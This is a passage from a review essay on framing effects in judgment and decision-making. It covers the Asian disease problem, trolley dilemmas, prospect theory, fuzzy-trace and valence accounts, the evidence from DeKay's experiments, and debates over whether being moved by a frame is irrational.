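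People probably give this advice so confidently partly because they borrow it from research on gambles. Loss aversion, the greater weight people give to losses, helps explain choices between risky options, but a leaflet about sunscreen doesn't ask anyone to choose between bets. The results of small studies also vary in both directions. Among the sun-protection studies, one with 58 participants had a correlation of 0.174 and another with 79 had one of −0.191, so someone who reads only one of them could end up believing either rule, depending on which one they read.

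Some papers also claim more than their numbers support. In *Effect of Information Framing on Wearing Masks During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the average intention to wear a mask was 4.679 after a message about benefits and 4.685 after a warning about costs, a difference of about d = 0.01 in favour of the warning. The paper still concludes that the message about benefits was more persuasive, because a regression coefficient was 0.793 in one group and 0.781 in the other.

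*Message framing materials applied to healthy eating decision-making for pregnant women* reports an advantage for warnings in a sample of 60. On the immediate consequences of diet, the two wordings differed significantly for two of seven topics, and the median rating was 5 under both wordings for all seven. *From Waste to Worth*, a 2026 study of how to sell bread close to its expiry date, still calls it unclear which message persuades consumers more.

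### Killing one or saving five

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. An experimenter can truthfully describe diverting it as saving the five or as killing the one.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave all their participants the same dilemmas, but used "kill" in the wording for half of them and "save" for the other half. The same people lived and died in both versions. Participants were more willing to act, rather than do nothing, when they read "save" than when they read "kill".

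Researchers who write moral dilemmas now treat the effect of the words "kill" and "save" as a source of error. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a set of dilemmas designed for experiments, uses both words in every story and neither in the final question. For example, one question asks about throwing a person out of an aircraft to keep the others in the air, rather than killing an injured person to save everyone else on board. Emotional language seems to matter less than might be expected, and *It's not right but it's permitted* describes its effect on moral judgments as significant but subtle.

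McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Valence framing means describing the same outcomes positively, as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. The average effect was d = 0.50 in experiments that gave each wording to a separate group. Effects were similar for students and non-students, and for online and laboratory participants. Correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate to 0.22.

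Neither figure is a good guide to trolley problems. Of the 243 effect sizes in one of the main comparisons, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions of it, and only 36 from all other kinds of moral scenario. McDonald and colleagues give an average of 0.46 for everything except the original problem and 0.53 for the modified versions. If each effect size counted equally, the other 36 would have to average about 0.28. This estimate is rough because meta-analyses give some studies more weight than others, but it suggests that the effect outside disease-type problems is closer to half the headline figure, even before any correction. The disease problem is also a doubtful test of moral judgment, because participants say which program they favour, not which one they think is right.

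The corrected figure of 0.22 is probably too low. McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a method that assumes small studies should scatter evenly around the average and adds imaginary studies until they do. In this case it added 93. Publication bias in this literature looks real, because many published results cluster right at the threshold for statistical significance. But disease-type problems make up about 85% of the effect sizes, so an average of 0.22 is hard to reconcile with the 0.60 from Many Labs, which needed no correction.

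McDonald and colleagues also dispute an earlier meta-analysis by Demaree-Cotton (2016), who concluded that wording leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged. Demaree-Cotton mistook the difference between two groups for the share of individuals who would change their minds.

The table compares these effects. For reference, the disease problem has a d of about 0.6.

| Kind of framing | Typical effect | Strength of evidence |
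|---|---|---|
| Attribute framing, attitudes to food | About half a point on a seven-point scale | Fairly strong on direction; the size varies widely between studies |
| Attribute framing, intentions to buy food | About zero | Weak, because few of the studies used equivalent labels |
| Success or failure rate of replications | d of about 0.45 to 0.7 for attitudes; up to 51 percentage points for choices | Five experiments by one team; confusion may inflate the effect on choices |
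| Goal framing | d from zero to about 0.1 | Strong, from several meta-analyses |
| Moral dilemmas | d = 0.50 before correction for publication bias, 0.22 after | Strong for disease-type problems, thin for trolley-type ones |

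## Why do equivalent descriptions lead to different choices?

The standard explanation of the disease problem is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, two years before the problem appeared. The theory fits the original result well, but it doesn't easily explain the effect of one detail of the wording. The sure program is described only by the people who live or only by the people who die, while the gamble's description includes both possibilities. When researchers add or delete mentions of either outcome, the framing effect can triple, vanish or reverse.

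### Prospect theory, step by step

In prospect theory, the wording can set the reference point from which people count gains and losses. With "200 people will be saved", the reference point is 600 deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain. With "400 people will die", the reference point is everyone being alive, so each death counts as a loss. Kühberger points out that none of the programs really offers a gain, because the most any of them can do is prevent deaths.

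A value function then turns numbers of lives into subjective value. Tversky and Kahneman published these median estimates in 1992:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra life adds slightly less value than the one before it. The first 100 lives saved are worth 57.5 units and the next 100 are worth 48.4. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion.

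Finally, decision weights take the place of the stated probabilities. People tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and as if moderate and large ones were smaller. If we leave the weights out for now and use the probabilities as stated, the four programs come out like this:

| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for sure | 200^0.88 | 105.9 |
| 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 92.8 |
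| 400 die for sure | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 |
| 2/3 chance that 600 die | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) | −417.7 |

Tversky and Kahneman found that people value a sure gain more than a gamble on gains, and see a sure loss as worse than a gamble on losses.

In this problem, the framing effect comes entirely from the curvature of the value function, although people often attribute it to loss aversion. The loss multiplier applies equally to both options in the loss frame, so it can't change which one is better. With a multiplier of 1, the sure loss is worth −194.9 and the gamble −185.6, so the gamble still has the higher value. If we keep the multiplier at 2.25 and raise the exponent to 1, which straightens the curve, both gain options are worth 200, both loss options are worth −900, and the framing effect disappears. Loss aversion would matter if a single option mixed gains with losses, as a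 bet on a coin toss does.

The curve alone makes the sure gain 14% better than its gamble, but the sure loss only 5% worse than its gamble, so people should prefer the gamble in the loss frame less strongly than they prefer the sure program in the gain frame. But in the 1981 experiment the two majorities were about the same size, with 78% choosing the gamble in the loss frame and 72% choosing the sure program in the gain frame. Decision weights can explain this mismatch. If people treat a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as though it were a 60% chance, the value of the gamble rises from −417.7 to −375.9.

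Under the 1992 version of the theory, the weights should also reverse the usual pattern when probabilities are low. People should gamble on an unlikely gain, as they do when they buy a lottery ticket, and play safe against an unlikely loss, as they do when they buy insurance. But Kühberger reports that his 1999 meta-analysis of disease-type problems found no such reversal.

Prospect theory also doesn't account for error. Taken literally, it implies that everyone with the same value function picks the option with the higher value, so it can't explain why 28% of the gain group in 1981 took the gamble. It doesn't apply to "80% lean" beef either, since a shopper reading the label faces no risk.

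The best evidence for reference points may come from animals, which can't read the descriptions. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven after pecking a key. The birds then chose between a sure four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings' choices shifted in the same way as people's. Other researchers have reported similar results with rats, capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and bonobos. These experiments make it plausible that expectations affect how animals, including people, take risks, but they don't show that replacing "saved" with "die" is enough to change a person's expectations.

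### What happens when half of the gamble goes missing

In the gain version of the disease problem, the gamble includes "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved". In prospect theory, this clause adds 2/3 × v(0), which is zero, to the gamble's value, so deleting it should not change people's choices.

Kühberger and Tanner tried this in 2010 with 558 people from the United States and Europe. They made choices about contaminated drinking water, genetically engineered crops, a fish disease and an endangered forest. Some read the gamble in full, some read only the part in which something was saved or lost, and others read only the part in which nothing was. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a preregistered replication with 1,119 people in China. The table shows the share who chose the gamble.

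| What the gamble mentioned | 2010, gain | 2010, loss | China, gain | China, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only the chance that all are saved, or that all die | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the chance that none are saved, or that none die | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

Deleting the supposedly worthless clause eliminated the framing effect in both experiments. Deleting the other clause made the effect much larger. Prospect theory can accommodate this second result, because a gamble described only by its chance of no gain or loss has zero value to compare with the value of the sure option.

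Zhou and colleagues changed the odds and the stakes in two further experiments. When the description mentioned both outcomes of the gamble, the framing effect appeared at 25%, 47% and 72% chances of saving everyone. At 72%, the loss version described only a 28% chance that the children in the story would be harmed, and 76% of people still took the gamble. This is further evidence against the reversal that decision weights should produce, although 28% is not a very small probability.

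The other experiment made the gamble about 20% better or worse than the sure option on average. In the gain frame, 50% of participants chose the gamble when it was better and 44% when it was worse. The difference should have been larger if people were weighing expected lives. But the same participants answered all the versions, so some may have noticed the similarity and repeated their earlier answers.

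A defender of prospect theory could reply that leaving out one of a gamble's outcomes changes how people understand the gamble. Someone who reads only that there is "a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" may assume that a few people survive even if the gamble fails. That would make the gamble more attractive in the gain frame and, by the same reasoning, less attractive in the loss frame, which is how choices moved. The reply is reasonable, but it requires a rule for how readers fill gaps, which prospect theory lacks. The rival theories are mostly attempts to supply such a rule or to do without one.

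### Some against none

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Reyna and Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, is based on memory research. It holds that people store the exact words and numbers they read separately from the gist, a rough version of what the information means. When they decide, they use the simplest gist that tells the options apart. They start with categories such as "some" and "none", then try "more" and "less", and turn to the exact numbers only if neither is enough. For example, $200 and $300 are both "some money", so people choosing between them compare which is more.

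In the disease problem, people can choose a program without comparing exact numbers. In the gain frame, they reduce the sure program to "some people will be saved" and the gamble to "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". The two differ only in that the gamble might save no one, so people choose the sure program. In the loss frame, the sure program becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". The possibility that no one dies makes the gamble look better.

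This explains why deleting clauses changes the framing effect. Without the clause about nobody being saved, both options reduce to "some people will be saved", which gives people no reason to prefer either. If only that clause remains, the contrast between some and none is starkest, and the framing effect grows. This also explains why changing the average number of lives at stake made so little difference in China.

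Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that young children should be less susceptible to framing effects than older ones, since in this theory the effects come from relying on gist, and people rely on gist more as they grow up. In *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* (1994), Reyna and Ellis gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children attended to the differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while the older children showed one. If framing effects came from immature or lazy thinking, we would expect the opposite.

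The theory's weak point is its use of "some", which can mean "some but not all" or "some and possibly all". The theory codes the gamble's best outcome, in which all 600 people are saved, as "some people will be saved", so "some" must have the second meaning. But then the sure program means "some and possibly all will be saved" in the gain frame and "some and possibly all will die" in the loss frame. These are no longer the same outcome, so a person who interprets "some" this way could prefer the first to the second without contrasting some with none.

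The theory is also vague about phrases such as "400 people will not be saved". Researchers who want a prediction have to decide for themselves whether "some not saved" counts as better than, worse than or equal to "none saved".

### Which side of the outcome the words mention

The explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, requires even less of the reader than fuzzy-trace theory does. In this account, people notice whether a description mentions the good side of an outcome, the bad side or both (its valence), and they prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad.

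In the gain frame, the description of the sure program mentions only survivors, so the program seems good. The description of the gamble mentions both possibilities, so the gamble seems mixed, and people prefer the sure program. In the loss frame, the sure program is described only by its deaths, so it seems bad and people prefer the mixed gamble.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this into arithmetic. They score a description +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side, and 0 if it mentions both. The preference for the gamble depends on this difference:

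score of the gamble − score of the sure option

The difference is 0 − 1 = −1 for the standard gain wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 for the standard loss wording.

The account predicts that some wordings of the sure option will reverse the framing effect. "400 people will not be saved" belongs to the gain frame because it uses the word "saved", but it mentions only the deaths. "200 people will not die" belongs to the loss frame but mentions only the survivors. If people respond to what the words mention, more of them should gamble in the gain frame than in the loss frame when these sure options are paired with fully described gambles. Kühberger found this reversal in 1995.

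The standard experiment changes two things at once. When Tversky and Kahneman replaced "saved" with "die", they also changed whether the sure option mentions the survivors or the deaths. If the second change causes the whole effect, then describing both options completely should remove it, because every description would then mention both good and bad outcomes. For many years the evidence seemed to confirm this. Several small studies found no framing effect when people read that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", or the equivalent in deaths.

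### "200" heard as "at least 200"

People may use the numbers but read them differently from how the experimenter meant them. In everyday speech, "I have $20" can often mean "I have at least $20". According to the lower-bounding hypothesis, many people similarly read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die".

Suppose a reader thinks that the true figure will probably be about 50 higher than the stated one. In the gain frame, the sure program then saves about 250 people, compared with an average of 200 for the gamble. In the loss frame, about 450 people die under the sure program, compared with an average of 400 under the gamble. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible would take the sure program in the first case and the gamble in the second. Explaining these choices doesn't require a curved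 value function or crude categories. The two sure programs are also no longer equivalent for this reader, so choosing differently in the two frames may not be a mistake.

Mandel tested this in 2014. He found no statistically significant framing effect when he put "exactly" before the numbers in the sure options, and a larger effect than usual when he put "at least" there. Among people given the standard wording, only those who said they had read the numbers as minimums showed a framing effect.

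Simmons and Nelson, however, reported that the effect persisted when "exactly" was added to the numbers. Chick, Reyna and Corbin trained people to read the numbers as exact and fill in missing information, quizzed them on their understanding, and still found a framing effect. Their test is more demanding than adding one word because they checked how people read the options. It seems that some people read the numbers as minimums and that this enlarges the effect, but that the effect doesn't depend on it.

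### Does the sure option feel better?

A simpler possibility is that "200 people will be saved" feels good and "400 people will die" feels bad. The gamble contains both good and bad news, so it would arouse a weaker or more mixed feeling. People would then choose the sure option when it sounds pleasant and the gamble when the sure option sounds unpleasant. Levin and Gaeth explained the effect of the beef labels by the good and bad associations of "lean" and "fat", and "saved" and "die" could work in the same way.

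If this is right, the frame should change how people feel about the sure option but have little effect on how they feel about the gamble. Kühberger and Gradl found this pattern in 2013 when they had people evaluate each option on its own instead of choosing between them. Kühberger suggests that risky-choice framing may therefore be a special case of attribute framing.

Ratings of the words themselves lead to a similar conclusion. Wallin and colleagues found that people's choice between two options could be predicted from the difference in how pleasant they thought the options were. According to *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, which summarises this work, the comparison depended only on the words describing the options and not on whether the problem as a whole was positive or negative. This is good evidence that pleasantness and choice are related, but weaker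 evidence that the feeling comes first, since people may call an option pleasant because they have already decided it is better.

In a 2006 brain imaging study, De Martino and colleagues reported more activity in the amygdala, a region that researchers often link with fear and anxiety, when people chose in line with the frame. When people chose against the frame, there was more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers link with mental effort. For a while, these results seemed to show that the frame provokes an emotion and that people sometimes overrule it.

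Later studies do not support this explanation well. Kühberger cites a 2017 study by Wang and colleagues in which a region at the front of the brain responded to the frame and the amygdala had no direct role. In the same year, Li and colleagues combined a new scanning study with a meta-analysis. They found that people's brain activity resembled that of someone at rest when they chose in line with the frame, and that of someone working on a task when they chose against it. They interpret this to mean that people who follow the frame are making less effort, and are not necessarily more emotional. Kühberger concludes that the imaging evidence can't show which theory is right. Inferring an emotion from activity in the amygdala was already a problem, because the region responds to many things besides fear.

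The evaluations of single options are therefore better evidence that feelings contribute to framing effects than the brain scans are. But even these evaluations may reflect an unemotional judgment that one description sounds better than another.

### Eighteen ways to describe one choice

Fuzzy-trace theory, the explicated valence account and the lower-bounding hypothesis all imply that the framing effect should disappear when both options are fully described. In fuzzy-trace theory, the contrasts between "some" and "none" then favor opposite choices and cancel out. In the explicated valence account, the effect depends on the description leaving out one side of the outcome, and a full description includes both. In the lower-bounding hypothesis, it depends on readers treating a number as a minimum, which a full description gives them no reason to do.

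DeKay and Dou tested this with 906 online participants and 521 students, using every combination of good-side, bad-side and complete descriptions. The effect did not disappear, which was hard to reconcile with any of the three theories, but only 97 people had chosen between fully described options. DeKay therefore repeated the experiment on a larger scale and reported the results in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*.

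He recruited 1,943 American adults online in spring 2024, using quotas to match the census on gender, race, ethnicity, region and income. He kept 1,697 after excluding duplicates, people who answered too fast or too slowly, and people who gave incomplete or contradictory answers. They were better educated than the country as a whole but otherwise fairly representative of it.

Each participant made four choices between a sure option and a gamble. A disease threatened 3,000 people, a drought threatened 24,000 acres of crops, an investment put $15,000 at risk, and a wildfire threatened 7,200 animals. In every scenario, the two options were equally good on average. The gamble's chance of saving everything was 40% for the disease, 50% for the drought, one in three for the investment and one in four for the wildfire.

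The sure option and the gamble can each mention the good side, the bad side or both, which makes nine combinations in each frame and 18 in all. DeKay assigned each person to one of the 18 combinations for all four scenarios. He also randomized which option came first, because DeKay and Dou had always listed the sure option first and that order may enlarge the framing effect.

The table shows how often people chose the gamble. The score is the valence of the gamble minus that of the sure option, so a higher score means the words favour the gamble.

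| Sure option mentions | Gamble mentions | Score | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good side | Bad side | −2 | 11% | 21% |
| Good side | Both | −1 | 24% | 26% |
| Both | Bad side | −1 | 18% | 28% |
| Good side | Good side | 0 | 37% | 52% |
| Both | Both | 0 | 25% | 35% |
| Bad side | Bad side | 0 | 21% | 30% |
| Both | Good side | +1 | 44% | 64% |
| Bad side | Both | +1 | 35% | 48% |
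| Bad side | Good side | +2 | 62% | 82% |

The standard framing effect compares two different rows. When the description of the sure option covered only its good side (the gain frame), 23.8% of participants chose the gamble, compared with 47.5% when it covered only the bad side (the loss frame). The gap is 23.7 percentage points, or a d of about 0.6 using the earlier conversion, so this sample reacted to the standard wording about as strongly as the participants in Many Labs.

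Among 477 people who saw complete descriptions of both options, 25.0% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. The gap shrank to 9.9 points (d of about 0.26) but was still statistically significant. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios and regardless of which option came first. In both comparisons, most people chose the sure option under either wording.

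The size and direction of the framing effect depend on which outcomes the options mention. In one pairing, the gain version's sure option mentions only survivors, and its gamble mentions only the chance of saving no one. The loss version's sure option mentions only deaths, and its gamble mentions only the chance that no one dies. The gap between the frames then grows from 24 points to 71. The effect reverses when the sure option is "400 people will not be saved" in the gain frame and "200 people will not die" in the loss frame, each against a complete gamble. People then gamble about 10 points more often in the gain frame.

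Each row of the table compares the two frames when both mention the same sides of the outcome. People gambled more often in the loss frame in all nine rows, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Words such as "die" therefore have some effect apart from that of which side of the outcome is mentioned. In *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, Dou and DeKay (2019) had already reported sizeable framing effects after allowing for the gist of the descriptions.

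#### Which theories do these results favour?

The evidence supports much of the explicated valence account and fuzzy-trace theory. Within each frame, people chose the gamble more often as the wording became more favourable to it. One extra point on the valence score multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by about 2.4. Prospect theory doesn't predict this, because it has no mechanism by which mentioning one side of an unchanged outcome would affect choices.

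However, the original versions of both theories wrongly predict no framing effect when the options are fully described. The lower-bounding hypothesis fails there too. Prospect theory does somewhat better. If the word "die" makes people think in terms of losses, they should take more risks even when the description also mentions the survivors. But the effect should then stay at its usual size, and it fell by more than half.

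DeKay compared how well eight versions of the theories predicted people's choices, using a measure that penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers. Three were versions of fuzzy-trace theory, four were of the explicated valence account, and one came from the lower-bounding hypothesis. Only a new version of the explicated valence account explained the remaining framing effect. It starts from Kühberger and Tanner's idea that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved".

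The new version therefore gives the bad side of the sure option a milder score when it is described as people "not saved". DeKay estimated that score from the data as −0.23 instead of −1. The complete description of the sure gain scores about +0.39, the average of +1 for the people saved and −0.23 for those not saved. The complete gamble still scores 0, because its bad outcome is worded as "no people" will be saved, so the sure option has a small advantage. In the loss frame, the signs are reversed. "200 people will not die" scores only +0.23, the complete sure loss averages about −0.39, and the gamble has the small advantage.

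In the standard problem, the advantage is a full point in each frame. The framing effect with complete descriptions should therefore be about 39% as large as the standard one. Measured in percentage points, it was 42% as large. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because DeKay estimated the milder score from the same choices the model was meant to explain.

He also did not preregister this version, and he already knew from the 2024 data that there was a leftover effect to explain. In this version's favour, the score he estimated in the new sample also removed the leftover effect in the two older samples. But all three samples came from the same research group and used nearly the same scenarios. A test by another team, with the prediction fixed in advance, would be much more convincing.

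The new version fits much better than the lower-bounding model unless each model may include a separate allowance for the frame. With that allowance, the lower-bounding model fits very slightly better, but the allowance is just another name for the framing effect that the theory is supposed to explain. The lower-bounding model also has trouble explaining why the wording of the gamble affected choices almost twice as much as the wording of the sure option. Mandel had found that people are less likely to read the numbers as minimums in the gamble, so under that model its wording should have mattered less.

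People's choices alone will probably not distinguish these theories. In its simplest form, the lower-bounding hypothesis gives every description the same score as DeKay and Dou's valence model, because reading a number as a minimum makes an option seem better if it mentions only survivors and worse if it mentions only deaths. An account based on feeling would rank the descriptions in much the same order. To tell the theories apart, researchers would have to ask people how they understood the numbers and how each option made them feel, preferably before they chose.

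Different people may also show the effect for different reasons. Huizenga and colleagues wrote prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory, a theory with separate fast and slow thinking, and a hybrid of these as mathematical models and compared them on the same data. Kühberger reports that the hybrid described most people best. In the commentary *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, Reyna (2023) calls the comparison a major contribution and notes that the models built on surprising results that fuzzy-trace theory had predicted, including the effect of deleting parts of the options.

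## Is it a mistake to be moved by a frame?

Explaining why people follow a frame doesn't settle whether they are wrong to do so. The case against them is that if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" report the same fact, someone who accepts the program under one description and rejects it under the other can't be responding to that fact. In the reference entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie quote the conclusion that Tversky and Kahneman drew in 1986: "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate." A theory of how people actually choose has to include framing effects, which a theory of how they should choose has to rule out.

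This argument assumes that a listener gets the same information from both descriptions. Many of its critics attack that assumption.

### What a listener learns from "half full"

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if a listener can't learn anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Sher and McKenzie accept that information-equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision, but deny that logically equivalent ones always should.

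In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie explain why the two are easy to confuse. Anyone who believes that a cup is half full can work out that it is half empty, so both beliefs support the same conclusions. But an experimenter can't give a participant a belief directly. The participant only learns that somebody described the cup as half full, and people may not use that phrase in the same circumstances as "half empty".

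Experiments show that they don't. In 2003, McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. According to figures in the blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called it half full if it had previously been empty, but only 31% did if it had previously been full. A listener can use this regularity to work backwards. Suppose she starts out thinking that the cup was equally likely to have been empty or full. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

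P(it was empty, given "half full") = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.31) ≈ 74%

P(it was empty, given "half empty") = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.69) ≈ 15%

The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but they should leave her with very different beliefs about what happened to the water.

Sher and McKenzie found the same pattern with dice. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Some of the dice were secretly weighted, so the results often differed from what the colours suggested. Among participants who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% reported the number of blacks if their die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

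Listeners pick up on this without noticing. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty one and asked them, as a supposed warm-up, to pour water from one into the other and put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups were now half full, so either one fit the request. Participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one, and follow-up questions showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) gives figures from a Dutch replication. When asked for a half-empty glass, 84% chose the one that had started full, and when asked for a half-full glass, 60% chose the one that had started empty.

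A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team and describe it to a supervisor. The team's success rate was always the same, but some participants read that its members were leaders in their fields and others that they were incompetent. Those who read about the leaders were much more likely than the others to report the team's success rate instead of its failure rate. A manager who hears that a team "succeeded 60% of the time" therefore has some reason to think better of it than one who hears that it "failed 40% of the time".

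### How much does the hint excuse?

If listeners draw such inferences, those inferences could produce attribute framing effects. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017) with 414 students, who imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. Some rated a player who "made 40% of his shots" and others rated a player who "missed 60%". The average ratings were 4.93 and 3.42 out of 10, respectively (d = 0.81).

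Other students read one of the same two descriptions but estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" estimated that he makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" estimated 49%. The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student, who saw every figure stated both ways ("made 40% of his shots and missed 60%"). The new students rated the player 5.50 on average when the estimate they received came from a "made" reader and 4.46 when it came from a "missed" reader (d = 0.40).

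The new students did nothing irrational, because a player who makes 40% of his shots is a better prospect if most players make fewer. So a reasonable inference is enough to produce a framing effect. But the experiment can't show how much of the ordinary effect comes from inference, because the two effect sizes, 0.81 and 0.40, did not differ significantly. All the students also read that the player's performance was "quite unusual", and Leong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have enlarged the effects.

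Wording may also often be a poor clue. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Speakers' choice of frame based on reference point*, repeated the glass experiment with 200 Japanese adults and got the same result. In two further experiments, people looked at an unrelated picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass before describing one that was half full. The picture changed their wording almost as much as the glass's history had, and hardly anyone mentioned the picture as a reason. So a listener who hears "half full" can't tell whether the speaker saw someone fill the glass or has another glass in mind.

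The clue is even weaker in scenarios that don't involve glasses of water. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* describes a study with 16 other scenarios, such as the share of healthy fats in supermarket products. After reading a percentage for one year, people guessed whether it had been lower or higher in an earlier year. They guessed "lower" only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% if the description were uninformative. In the paper's own experiments, speakers mentioned what had grown mainly when they were describing a change, and tended to mention whatever made up the majority when they were describing the present situation.

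Bayes' rule also shows when a listener should ignore the wording. The calculation for the cup worked because speakers chose different words in different circumstances. A butcher who labels all his beef "lean", however fatty it is, tells the shopper nothing about how it compares with other beef. She has good reason to be moved by a friend's choice of words, but much less by an advertiser's. This limits the defence quite a lot, because many people meet attribute frames in marketing.

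In most experiments, the wording carries no information, because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants don't know that, so it may be reasonable for them to infer something from the wording, even though the inference is wrong. If researchers told them that a coin toss had picked the wording, any framing effect that remained would be much harder to defend.

Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether information leakage matters in the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, people read complete descriptions of both programs, chose one, and then described them to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described its outcome as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so a listener could infer something about the speaker's preference from the wording of the sure program. But participants tended to describe the gamble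 by both the chance of saving people and the chance of deaths, whereas the standard problem mentions only one, so it's unclear what a listener could infer from the standard wording.

Even a clear hint about another person's preference would not help the reader much in the disease problem. The preference is worth following if that person knows something the reader doesn't, but the programs are imaginary and the reader has already seen all the facts about them.

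### Is "200" the same as "600 minus 400"?

The usual proof that the two sure programs are the same is a subtraction, which Mandel calls the "proof-by-arithmetic argument", according to Kühberger. Mandel objects that the subtraction works only if both numbers are exact. A reader who takes them as minimums is right to treat the two programs differently. But experiments that added "exactly" to the numbers produced conflicting results on whether this removes the framing effect, and the effect persisted in people trained to read the numbers as exact.

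Complete descriptions help show how much of the framing effect this ambiguity could excuse. A complete description says that 200 of 600 people will live and 400 will die, so even if readers take both numbers to mean "at least," exactly 200 must live. When DeKay described both options completely, the gap between the frames fell from about 24 percentage points to 10. The ambiguity can therefore excuse at most about 14 of the 24 points, and probably fewer, because complete descriptions also remove other possible causes of the effect.

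*On glasses half full or half empty* takes the middle position that we have to settle what a rational reader would understand by the options before we can ask whether her choice is rational. That seems right, and it means no single verdict can cover all framing effects. Some choices are still mistakes, however. In 1981, 73% of participants chose a pair of gambles that was $10 worse than another pair at the same odds. They could see every amount, and no reasonable interpretation makes losing $760 better than losing $750.

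### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that someone can rationally value an act differently under two descriptions even while knowing that they describe the same act. In his example, from Greek tragedy, King Agamemnon's fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon knows that "following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" describe the same killing, but it seems better to him than failing his ships and his people under the first description and worse under the second.

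In standard theory, Agamemnon's preferences are incoherent because he ranks the same act both above and below the alternative. Bermúdez replies that each description of the act brings out real reasons. Agamemnon has duties as a commander and as a father, and he would miss something important if he thought about killing his daughter in only one of these ways.

Kühberger doubts this extends to equivalence framing. It is hard to see what different reasons "70% success" and "30% failure" could highlight. The Agamemnon case looks more like emphasis framing, and few theorists think responding to emphasis framing is irrational in itself.

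Another objection applies even to Agamemnon. A standard theorist can treat the killing as one act with two features that he should weigh together. While he is torn, he has two sets of reasons but not yet two preferences. If he had both preferences and acted on each as its description came up, he would be easy to exploit. He would pay a little to fail his people instead of murdering his daughter, then a little more to follow Artemis's will instead of failing his people. He would then have paid twice and still kill Iphigenia.

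Bermúdez can answer that nobody who knows the descriptions are equivalent would trade in this way. But he would then be conceding a good deal, because if Agamemnon takes both descriptions into account before he decides, his decision shouldn't depend on which one he heard last. The example strongly supports considering a hard choice under several descriptions, but it does little to defend people who see only one and go along with it.

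### Can anyone trust a moral intuition?

Framing effects raise a further problem in ethics, because many philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence for moral theories. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses these effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Suppose a person thinks it permissible to divert a runaway trolley after reading that this will "save" five people, but would think it wrong after reading that it will "kill" one. The word in the questionnaire can't make the act right or wrong, so one of these judgments is false. If wording often has this effect, any given intuition has a substantial chance of being false, and people who know this shouldn't rely on an intuition without something else to confirm it.

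Information leakage is a weaker defence of being moved by a frame in trolley problems than in the ground beef case, because the reader of a trolley problem already knows how many people will live and die. The word "kill" may reveal that the writer disapproves, but that matters only if the reader has reason to think the writer is a better judge of right and wrong.

Demaree-Cotton's reply is that the measured effects are too small to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. To see what is at stake, suppose that a share s of people would change their verdict with the wording. Each of them is right under one wording and wrong under the other. If people meet the two wordings equally often, then:

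share of judgments that are wrong ≥ s / 2

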